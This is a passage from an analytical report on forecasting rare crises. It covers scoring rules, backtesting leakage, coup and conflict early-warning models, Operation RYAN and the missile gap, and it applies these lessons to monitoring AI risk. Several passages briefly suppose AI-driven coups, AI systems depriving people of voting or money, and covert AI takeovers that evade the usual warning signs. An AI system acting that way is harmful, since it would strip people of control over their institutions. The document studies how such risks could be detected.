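The CIA had the same difficulty. Schweitzer writes that the agency's studies "successfully predicted non-events", because they gave low probabilities to wars that didn't break out. He acknowledges that until a war did break out, it was hard to know how well the method could predict one.

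### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

Forecasters can show skill on events that would come earlier in the process, such as a Chinese developer matching the best American model or a supplier refusing to renew a rival's contract. The Brier score measures the error in a probability forecast:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecaster's record is the average score over many forecasts, and lower is better.

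The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true probability is q, the average score to expect from a forecast of p is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This expression has slope 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating to seem confident or hedging to seem careful therefore worsens the expected score.

Rare events are a poor test of skill, even with this score. In the 1,000 country-years above, a forecaster who always gave a 2% probability would average 0.0196. One who gave 14% after each signal and 0.45% otherwise would average 0.0177. Luck could easily outweigh that difference for many years, so skill becomes clear much sooner on questions with less certain answers.

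Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to the long-term risks people care about most. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the first 38 outcomes. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, but it is useless for predicting a sudden change.

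The tournament's forecasts on AI were especially poor. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%.

Forecasters can also learn more from some nearer events than from others. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked eight superforecasters how much various events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They weighted each change by how likely the event was, and scored it as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from knowing the final answer. A popular forecasting question about compute restrictions scored 0.13%, while a question about AI systems depriving many people of things like voting, movement or access to their money scored 3.55%. The highest score was 6.34%, for AI causing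 large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively.

Eight people are too few for a reliable ranking, and extinction is a different danger from a coup. But the low scores suggest that even perfect forecasts of nearer events would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The same institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reached a similar conclusion about people who disagreed strongly over that risk. The answer to one of the best questions it found that would be settled by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

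### Replaying the past

An observer can also check whether an indicator would have given warning of earlier events, using only the information available at the time. For example, a replay of early April 2026 should use Epoch AI's chip ownership data as first published, even though it counted Oracle's chips twice. Monitors therefore need to keep every version of their data.

When a warning signal is tested on past data, later information easily gets into the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly beat older statistical methods, and only those four had errors of this kind. Some had filled gaps in the data using the cases they later used for testing. After corrections, the advantage disappeared in three papers and almost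 disappeared in the fourth.

Reliability is also hard to measure when there are few events to test on. Another of the papers tested its model on only 11 outbreaks of civil war and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could be anything from mediocre to excellent.

Judging forecasts only by how well they predicted disasters favors those that exaggerate the risk. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) compared the best possible forecast in a simulation with one deliberately set far too high. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the exaggerated one. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35. A review of warning signs before past wars therefore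 needs to include tense periods that ended peacefully, or it will favor forecasters who always predict war.

AI models are harder to test on past events than people given old newspapers, because a model's training data may include the outcome. Even a little of this knowledge can make a model look much more accurate. If it moves a forecast halfway to the truth, the Brier score falls by 75%, because halving an error divides its square by four.

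Researchers often check whether a model has memorised answers by comparing its scores on events before and after its training data ends. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after that date, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did better on the older questions, which the usual check would have mistaken for memorisation. They did better because a model's training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later periods. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing each model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the events.

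The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that questions written from old news reports tend to be about events that happened, because newspapers rarely report that an unlikely event did not occur.

A careful replay of past events can show that an indicator would have detected events such as DeepSeek's sudden progress in January 2025 or a coup carried out by soldiers. The same indicator might still miss a coup carried out by AI systems, which might not need the meetings and troop movements that exposed earlier plots.

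### Borrowing a base rate

Similar events can supply a starting probability, but people can reasonably disagree about which events are similar. An AI-driven coup in the United States might belong with all coups, with coups in rich democracies, or with executives taking control of companies. Schweitzer described past examples in political analysis as "ambiguous or inapplicable". The choice has a large effect on what the same signal means:

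| Borrowed base rate | Probability after one signal with a likelihood ratio of 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 4% |
| 2% a year | 14% |
| 5% a year | 30% |

Past coup rates also reflect obstacles that AI might remove. Some plots failed, or never began, because soldiers would not obey. If AI systems replaced those soldiers, the historical rate could be too low, though it could be too high if AI made plots easier to detect. Past rates are best for catching wild estimates. Someone who puts the chance of a coup next year at 40% should be able to explain why next year would be so different from previous years. Past rates can't show how well an indicator works, because they contain no information about its detection rate.

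### Asking experts for likelihood ratios

Experts can estimate how likely a reading would be if the event were coming and how likely if it weren't, even when nobody can count how often either happens. Zlotnick thought people were better at judging one piece of evidence than at combining many. In an experiment the CIA published in *A Theorem for Prediction*, people's likelihood ratios, when combined, typically implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, while their overall judgement was only 2 to 1. They may have been too cautious when adding up the evidence. But if their ratios treated overlapping evidence as independent, 2 to 1 might have been closer to the truth.

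Fisk tested the method on a real crisis. At the end of August 1969, six CIA analysts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. Their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave an overall estimate and judged how likely each new event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. For five of the six, the probabilities calculated from these judgments with Bayes' rule were lower than their overall estimates. No attack came, so the lower probabilities looked better, but so would those from any method that lowered everyone's estimates.

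The clearer benefit was a record of why the analysts disagreed. One thought that Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Beijing had no bearing on the chance of war, while another saw it as strong evidence against war. Such a record also lets people correct a judgement when circumstances change. Evidence about a government's intentions gets weaker with age, so Schweitzer's group discarded old evidence and recalculated using only evidence from a fixed recent period.

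Some experts adjust their answers to get the result they want. Schweitzer found that this was rare and almost stopped once the reports no longer linked names to the main estimates. Evidence is also harder to interpret when it might change the outcome. President Kennedy's 1962 warning to the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba could have been a sign that he expected missiles, but its purpose was to prevent them. Similarly, a new limit on AI companies could be a sign that officials see more danger, but it could also reduce that danger. Zlotnick suggests that experts judge the overall effect of such evidence directly, starting from even odds.

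Experts' likelihood ratios remain opinions until the event happens, but they may be enough to make a decision even when they vary widely. Suppose some experts think a reading is twice as likely before an AI-driven coup as at other times, and others think it is 20 times as likely. With a 2% base rate, the probability of a coup after that reading is between 4% and 29%. At the costs used earlier, the audit is worthwhile across this whole range, and the nationwide halt is not worthwhile even at 29%. Suspending a model is worthwhile above 4.8%, so only that decision depends on which experts are right.

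## How well have warning systems predicted wars, coups and financial crises?

Ordinary wars, coups and financial crises have happened often enough for researchers to test systems that warn of them, but nobody can yet check an expert's likelihood ratio for an AI-driven coup. The best systems are fairly good at identifying the countries most at risk. They are much worse at predicting when these events will start, and they often miss them in countries that have been calm.

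### Forecasting political instability two years ahead

The Political Instability Task Force is a research group that the CIA funds. Its best-known model, which Goldstone, Bates and colleagues set out in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), tries to forecast civil wars, mass killings by governments and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a central government or a sharp move from democracy towards autocracy. It uses only four facts about a country:

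- its type of government, in five categories
- its infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority

The type of government matters most. Other things being equal, partial democracies in which hostile blocs treat politics as winner-take-all had about 37 times the odds of instability that full autocracies such as North Korea had.

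Instability began only 141 times in about 7,500 country-years, so the researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. They matched each of the 117 outbreaks with usable data to three stable countries, chosen at random from the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared it with three African countries that had stayed stable from 1965 to 1971, using data on all four from 1967. They set the model's threshold so that it misclassified unstable and stable countries at about the same rate.

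The model got about 80% of both groups right. But a quarter of the cases in the matched sample were outbreaks, which is far more than in the real world. When the researchers replayed the decade from 1995 to 2004 with almost every country included, the same accuracy meant something very different:

| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 468 | 1,246 |
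| Share that came before an outbreak | 25% | 1.7% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 86% |
| False alarm rate | 18% | 19% |
| Share of warnings that were right | 60% | 7% |

The model flagged 251 country-years in that decade, and instability followed 18 of them. Its likelihood ratio was about 4.5, roughly half that of the invented indicator in the previous section. It was more useful for ruling countries out, because instability followed only 3 of the 995 country-years it didn't flag.

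The model also seems to contain almost no information about timing. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 14 were in the highest-scoring tenth of country-years, which implies a risk of about 11% a year in that group. At a constant 11%, 45% of such countries would become unstable within five years and 69% within ten, close to the almost half and nearly 70% that Goldstone and colleagues estimated separately. The model therefore identified countries that were fragile for a long time, but not the year in which they would become unstable. Using data from four years before an outbreak, instead of two, reduced its accuracy only to about 75%.

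The replay was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers recalculated the weight of each variable using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables after studying the whole period. Only four of the 21 outbreaks were new to them. The model flagged three of those four, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model's accuracy had peaked in those same ten years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explain only part of the decline. The causes of instability seem to change over time, so even a model that has passed a ten-year test can stop working.

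### Tension in newspapers before wars

News coverage changes daily, so it might predict timing better than infant mortality does. *Early warning signals for war in the news* (Chadefaux, 2014) used a century of newspaper articles to build a weekly index of tension around each country, then tested it on the wars that began after 1900, using only information available at the time.

Chadefaux reports that the index forecast over 70% of large wars and gave false alarms in 16% of observations. News improved the predictions up to a year before wars between states and up to six months before civil wars. Civil wars may give shorter notice because rebels have more reason than governments to prepare in secret.

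A false alarm rate of 16% is still high for a weekly index. In a typical week, about 27 of the 166 countries would have a false alarm, while the world has had about two new wars a year. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.16, or about 4.4, almost the same as for the Task Force model. If a country started with an estimated 2% chance of war, a warning would raise the estimate to about 8%. Chadefaux also reports predicting the start of a war with "up to 85% confidence", a figure that describes only the strongest warnings.

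### Forecasting deaths month by month

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run it and publish forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres across. They have also held two public competitions, which are especially good evidence of how well conflict can be predicted because the teams had to submit forecasts before the events happened.

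*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes a contest in which fifteen teams forecast how the number of conflict deaths in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. A basic test was whether their forecasts were more accurate than always predicting no change.

The organisers have described the result in two ways. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reported that models could learn to beat a baseline over those months, while *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reported that the no-change forecast beat most of the models on common measures. Both can be true if a few models did well or if the ranking depended on the measure. *United They Stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) found that a forecast combining all the entries was better than the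 average entry, which is an easier test than beating the no-change forecast.

Even sophisticated models tended to miss the start of fighting in peaceful places. One reason is that a single number poorly expresses a small chance of disaster. Suppose one district has a 60% chance of two deaths next month and another has a 1% chance of 120. The average is 1.2 deaths in both, but only the second district needs an emergency plan. Forecasters who must name the most likely outcome there will say zero and be right 99 times in 100.

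The second competition therefore asked for a probability for every possible number of deaths. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries covering July 2024 to June 2025, along with test forecasts for 2018 to 2023. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to quantities:

score = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer. H(x) is 0 if x is below the true number of deaths and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, its score is how far that number is from the true number of deaths.

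In a square with a 10% chance of ten deaths and a 90% chance of none, a forecaster who gives exactly those odds scores 0.1 if nothing happens and 8.1 if the deaths occur, for an average of 0.9. A forecaster who always predicts zero scores 0 or 10, for an average of 1.0. Knowing the true odds is therefore only 10% better than always predicting zero. If the true risk were 1%, the advantage would be only 1%.

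The winner for the small squares, which Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues describe in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), first estimates whether anyone will die in a square and then how many. It combines many decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. These are the average scores of the team's main model in the test years:

| Year | Main model | Predicting no deaths anywhere | Model's advantage over that | Repeating the last known figure |
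|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% | 0.386 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 12% | 0.144 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 11% | 0.165 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 2% | 0.970 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1% | 1.457 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 4% | 9.750 |

The model beat both simple forecasts every year, but its advantage almost disappeared in the two deadliest years, when a warning system is most valuable. The score for predicting no deaths equals the average number of deaths in a square, so 2022 was more than eight times as deadly as 2020. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region caused much of the difference.

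Peace can be as hard to predict as war. The forecasts for 2023 used data up to October 2022, when the fighting in Ethiopia was still intense. The two sides signed a peace agreement a few days after the data ended. That is probably why assuming deaths would stay at their last known level did over 40 times worse in 2023 than predicting no deaths at all.

These small margins may hide real skill. Fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths in an average month, and the main model's yearly score rose and fell almost exactly with the total number of deaths. A few very deadly squares can outweigh better forecasts everywhere else. Mittermaier and colleagues simulated better and worse forecasts and concluded that small differences in score can reflect large differences in quality. Where violence did occur, their models clearly beat the simple forecasts. But they were better at predicting where people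 would die than when, and some misses were serious. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but a significant number of people died.

Other errors come from spreading the risk too widely. The main VIEWS forecast for early 2023 predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares on the border between Kenya and Somalia, but only 7 squares reached that level. The model in *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) predicted 8. It finds past conflicts with a similar shape in space and time and bases its forecast on what happened next. Schincariol chose this example to illustrate the method, but the model also did better than VIEWS in the paper's wider comparison. It starts from places with deaths in the previous year, so it is better suited to following a war than to predicting a new one.

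### Coups

Coups are common enough to study but rare in any given country. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, or about seven a year, and around half succeeded.

The Task Force model covers some coups. Its adverse regime changes include bloodless military coups against democratic governments, though one general replacing another would usually not count. The model got about 88% of cases right for regime changes in the matched sample, compared with about 80% for civil wars. That sample had only 49 regime changes, and the model's accuracy would similarly fall once the stable countries were put back.

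In *Political Fragility*, a more recent study from the International Monetary Fund, Cebotari and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to find the conditions that tend to precede coups. Low growth, high inflation, conflict and political instability raised the risk and reinforced one another, especially in poor and badly governed countries. The model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023, including those in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

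That is a good detection rate, but its value depends on how many other countries also had high scores. Several Sahel countries had been poor, violent and badly governed for years before their armies took over, so their high scores described long-term weakness more than they predicted a coup in a particular month. Plotters also have good reason to hide the date, which a government might learn from an informer but is unlikely to infer from inflation figures.

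### Currency crises and the crash of 2008

Economists can use monthly data on prices, trade and banks, which is more detailed than most data on coups. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, used such data to develop the signals approach, studying 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They set a threshold for each of 15 indicators and counted each crossing as a correct signal if a crisis followed within 24 months.

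They compared indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the detection rate, with both counted in months. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. An overvalued currency was the best indicator, with a ratio of 0.19. It signaled in about 25% of the months in the two years before a crisis and in about 5% of other months. Imports had a ratio above 1, so they signaled more often in quiet times than before crises.

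A ratio of 0.19 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.3, only slightly better than the political models. Yet the chance of a crisis after a signal was 67%, compared with 7% for the Task Force model. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. About 28% of the months in the sample had a crisis within the next two years, because the countries were crisis-prone and the window was long. Multiplying odds of 28 to 72 by 5.3 gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With a base rate of 2%, the chance of a crisis after the same signal would be about 10%.

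The 1997 Asian crisis was an early test of models for predicting currency crises. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) examined how well three models that predated the crisis would have forecast it in late 1996. Two would have been no use, and the third, the signals model, would have been somewhat informative but still unreliable.

Models of currency crises were not designed to predict a crisis like that of 2008, which began among American banks and mortgage lenders. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested many suggested causes in 107 countries and could not link most of them to how badly each country suffered. Their task was easier than that of a real warning system, because they already knew when the crisis had happened.

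Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, were more positive. They started with the indicators that had worked best in more than 80 earlier papers and found that countries with larger central bank reserves in 2007 tended to suffer less in the crisis that followed. Because earlier research had already identified reserves as a useful indicator, this result is harder to dismiss as an explanation made up afterwards. But while low reserves show that a shock would hurt a country, they don't predict the shock itself.

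### Do systems slow down before they collapse?

All these methods rely on data from past crises. A theory from ecology suggests a way to do without it. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, Scheffer and colleagues (2009) argue that very different systems, such as lakes, climates and markets, may all recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

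A ball in a bowl shows why. In a steep bowl, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further, until a small push sends it over the edge. The simplest mathematical version is:

next deviation = α × current deviation + random shock

Here α is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. It rises towards 1 as recovery slows. If the shocks have variance σ², the deviations have variance σ² ÷ (1 − α²), which grows without limit as α approaches 1:

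| α | Periods to recover halfway | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer would therefore check whether each reading is becoming more like the one before it and whether the readings are spreading out more. Neither check requires a record of earlier collapses, which makes the idea attractive for AI.

Much of the historical evidence that slow recovery from shocks warns of collapse comes from systems that did collapse, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that this inflates the results. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point, some of which collapsed purely by chance. When they looked only at the ones that collapsed, the usual warning signs appeared much more often than they should have. A system that collapses by chance has usually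 drifted in one direction for a while, which looks like slow recovery. Researchers who study only collapses will therefore find warning signs even where no warning was possible. Experiments on many similar systems could avoid the problem, but nobody can run such experiments on governments.

The theory also did badly on financial markets. Guttal and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, examined American and European share prices over the past century and found no slowing down before major crashes. They found that prices did become more variable, but warn that this can also give false alarms.

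AI competition is poorly suited to this method. It has no stable state to return to, since compute, model scores and spending all grow quickly. Even if an observer could remove the trend, there would be very little data. With twelve quarterly readings, an estimate of 0.5 for α would have a margin of error of about 0.5, so the observer could not tell a healthy system from one near collapse.

### Can AI give better warnings?

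AI systems can read far more news, satellite images and official documents than human analysts can. But *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) concluded that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy. The study, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, drew on a review of research and interviews with officials, academics and companies.

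They give two main reasons. The first is that wars and coups are rare, and governments and researchers have not recorded their causes systematically. Weather forecasters also have to predict rare events, but a cyclone resembles the ordinary storms they see all the time. The second is that individuals can change history on impulse. The Tunisian fruit seller whose death set off the Arab uprisings would not have been on any government's list of people to watch.

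The more precise the question, the shorter the notice that current tools can give:

| What the tool predicts | Typical time ahead |
|---|---|
| A country's general risk of instability | Years |
| The result of an expected event, such as an election | Months |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks |

Long-range scores can also be accurate but useless. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts calm in Denmark and instability in Niger, which policymakers would expect without a model. They also cite more impressive successes, including a company whose AI reportedly anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But a famous success is weak evidence that a tool is reliable unless someone has also counted its false alarms.

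They expect AI to be most useful for tracking risk factors more closely and for working out what might happen just after a shock. They compare this to forest fires, where AI could track the dry wood and predict the fire's path even if it can't predict when someone will strike a match.

Language models might forecast better than older methods because they can draw on the politics and history in their training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests this with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on the Horn of Africa and the Middle East from 2020 to 2024. The models forecast first from their training alone, then with news summaries and conflict data from the previous three months. Comparing the two sets of forecasts can help separate recall from reasoning. But both models were trained on text from the early part of that period, so a correct "forecast" for 2020 could be recall of an event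 described in that text.

More complex AI has so far not clearly improved conflict forecasts. Mittermaier and colleagues write that deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, has not yet fulfilled its potential in this field, probably because there are too few conflicts to learn from. Their winning entry used older methods. The language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and may learn more from the same few cases, but they still can't draw on decisions that leaders haven't made.

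### What carries over to AI

Risk is probably easier to judge than timing for AI too. An observer could use voting rights, contracts and the number of alternative suppliers to judge which developers one person could most easily take over, or which countries would suffer most if a supplier cut them off, much as an economist might look at a central bank's reserves. Predicting when a takeover or cut-off will happen would be much harder, and the record of past forecasts gives little reason to trust anyone who claims to do it.

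AI monitors should also copy the practice of comparing forecasts with an assumption of no change. In July 2026, someone who assumed each morning that no Chinese developer would set a new national record would have been right on most days and wrong on the 16th, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A forecasting method that can't beat that assumption adds nothing. The Task Force's experience suggests that the method can be simple, since neural networks did not do substantially better than its four-variable model.

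The statistical models themselves don't transfer to AI. The Task Force had data on 117 outbreaks, while AI monitors have no past cases to learn from. Past violence is one of the best predictors of future violence, as Vesco and colleagues note, but AI has no equivalent history. The political models also use the wrong indicators. The United States has low infant mortality and no wars in neighboring countries, so the Task Force model would give it a low score whatever was happening inside its AI companies. The score would rise sharply only if analysts reclassified the country as a partial democracy with winner-take-all politics, which would multiply its odds of instability by about 14.

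AI also changes much faster than the conditions in these models. The Task Force could use two-year-old data because infant mortality and political systems usually change little in two years. At 2025's rate of growth, a two-year-old estimate of the world's AI compute would be only a ninth of the current total. The Task Force model seems to have become less accurate within about a decade of its best results, so an AI indicator could become outdated before researchers have enough cases to test it.

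## What happens when rivals act on warning signs about each other?

A forecaster who wrongly predicts a civil war usually loses only some credibility. If a nuclear-armed government wrongly predicts aggression by a rival, it may prepare to attack, and the rival may treat those preparations as a warning sign. Monitoring probably increased fear in one well-documented Cold War case and eventually reduced it in another.

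### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published. The effort became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 CIA history, describes how American aircraft began flying straight at Soviet airspace in February 1981 and turning back at the last minute. That summer, 83 allied ships slipped past Soviet surveillance into the Norwegian Sea. Fischer thinks RYAN used spies to make up for these gaps in Soviet radar and satellite warning. NATO also planned to put new missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Andropov believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with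 thirty for missiles fired from the United States.

In February 1983 the KGB sent its foreign stations a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders and bankers were doing. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* describes other signs the planners considered, such as unusually full car parks, officials suddenly leaving dinners, museums evacuating their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock on a large scale. The Soviet Union and its allies didn't settle on a final list of 292 items until 1986.

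Some of these indicators were sensible. For example, activity at missile depots would probably increase before an attack. But car parks can also fill during a budget dispute, and blood drives can follow a train crash, so many of the likelihood ratios must have been close to 1. A long list also makes coincidences almost certain. If each of 292 indicators had a 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others, about three would appear in a typical week, and only about one week in 19 would have none.

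The reporting system probably made this worse. The KGB wanted reports on some targets at least every two weeks, and it created 300 posts to transmit and assess them. An officer risked little by reporting a full car park but might seem lazy if he reported nothing. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered the work a "burdensome waste of time" but did it anyway. Fischer cites a former KGB officer who said that RYAN reports went into the Politburo's daily briefings, where readers may not have known how little the collectors believed in them.

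The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) investigated in 1989 and completed its report in February 1990. According to Miles, the board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, and the reports made them more anxious.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes PFIAB's figure of more than 40,000 weighted elements in the model's database. According to an American intelligence estimate that PFIAB cites, Soviet analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. A growing American lead could therefore produce a warning of war without any evidence that Americans wanted one. An observer of AI would make the same mistake by treating a rival's lead in chips as evidence that the rival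 intended to attack.

### How dangerous was 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised launching nuclear weapons. That autumn's manoeuvres included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers, and some participants mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes". Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, notes that features like these matched some of the KGB's indicators.

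Historians disagree about how Soviet leaders reacted. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, report that the Soviet Union put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. PFIAB concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive also considers the danger real, though it found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

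Miles, who used archives from across Eastern Europe, thinks the near-war is a myth. In 1983 RYAN was still mainly a research project on using computers in intelligence, and a month before Able Archer the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The claim that RYAN made Moscow fear Able Archer rests largely on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Soviet leaders' memoirs don't mention the exercise. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that Miles also disputes the timing of the alert, which he says ended before Able Archer began.

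The evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first that November is therefore weak, but there is better evidence of a lasting fear. Soon after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister complained publicly that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. Even so, Andropov had said privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Most KGB records remain closed, so historians may not settle how much RYAN added to the fear.

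American analysts may have made the opposite mistake. In 1984 they concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. They had not compared Soviet military moves with American ones over the same period, so they could not tell whether one side was reacting to the other. PFIAB recommended setting out several explanations and estimating how likely each was and how much harm would come from wrongly rejecting it. Believing the Soviets were afraid would have done little harm if they were only pretending, but dismissing real fear could have led to more provocative exercises.

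Luck may have helped too. An American intelligence officer in Europe, Leonard Perroots, noticed the Soviet air force's higher alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. PFIAB called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, adds that President Reagan's belief in the scare was one reason he later sought steadier relations. If Miles is right, that belief was mistaken but still made war less likely.

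### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the world's first two satellites. American analysts knew that it could build ICBMs, but not how many it had built. One estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap".

The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) lowered the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. Even the low end of the earlier projection was more than five times too high. The same evidence supported the existing estimate of medium-range missiles, so analysts had not simply become more optimistic overall.

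The CIA (1975) blamed the missile gap controversy on a major "information gap", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It puts more weight on how the Soviet successes of 1957 influenced analysts, politicians and the public.

American satellites were especially useful because Soviet launchers were large. Suppose photographs had covered a random tenth of the possible launch sites. If the Soviet Union had 150 launchers at separate sites, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one in seven million. With ten launchers, it would be about 35%. Satellites could therefore rule out a huge force long before they had covered enough sites to count a small one. Satellite monitoring of data centres has a similar strength, but it can't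 detect better algorithms.

Even good evidence took months to gain acceptance. According to Military Wiki, Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through satellite photographs in January 1961 and found no launchers. The contents page of CIA (1961) shows that the official estimate in June still contained separate positions from the State Department, the Army and the Navy. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay partly to how badly the new evidence fitted what analysts expected.

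### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring a dangerous AI race by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Their proposal would require much harder judgements than counting missile launchers.

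*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) sets out their reasoning. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, could dominate the others. Rivals would therefore watch each other's progress and disable any project that got too close, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. Expecting this, no state would make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. To make the arrangement safer, governments would keep talking to each other and put data centres far from cities so that attacking the centres would not kill civilians.

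Nuclear deterrence works if a state can recognise an attack and strike back, but MAIM requires a state to pick out a dangerous project from many ordinary ones before it succeeds. Suppose two governments each review the other's AI programme monthly, and each review has a 1% chance of leading to sabotage by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in five years is about 70%. An error rate of 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 11%.

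Fear would make such errors more likely. A government might think that defeat would be a hundred times as bad as sabotaging a rival by mistake. Under the threshold explained earlier, it should then carry out the sabotage if it saw even a 1% chance that the rival was about to win.

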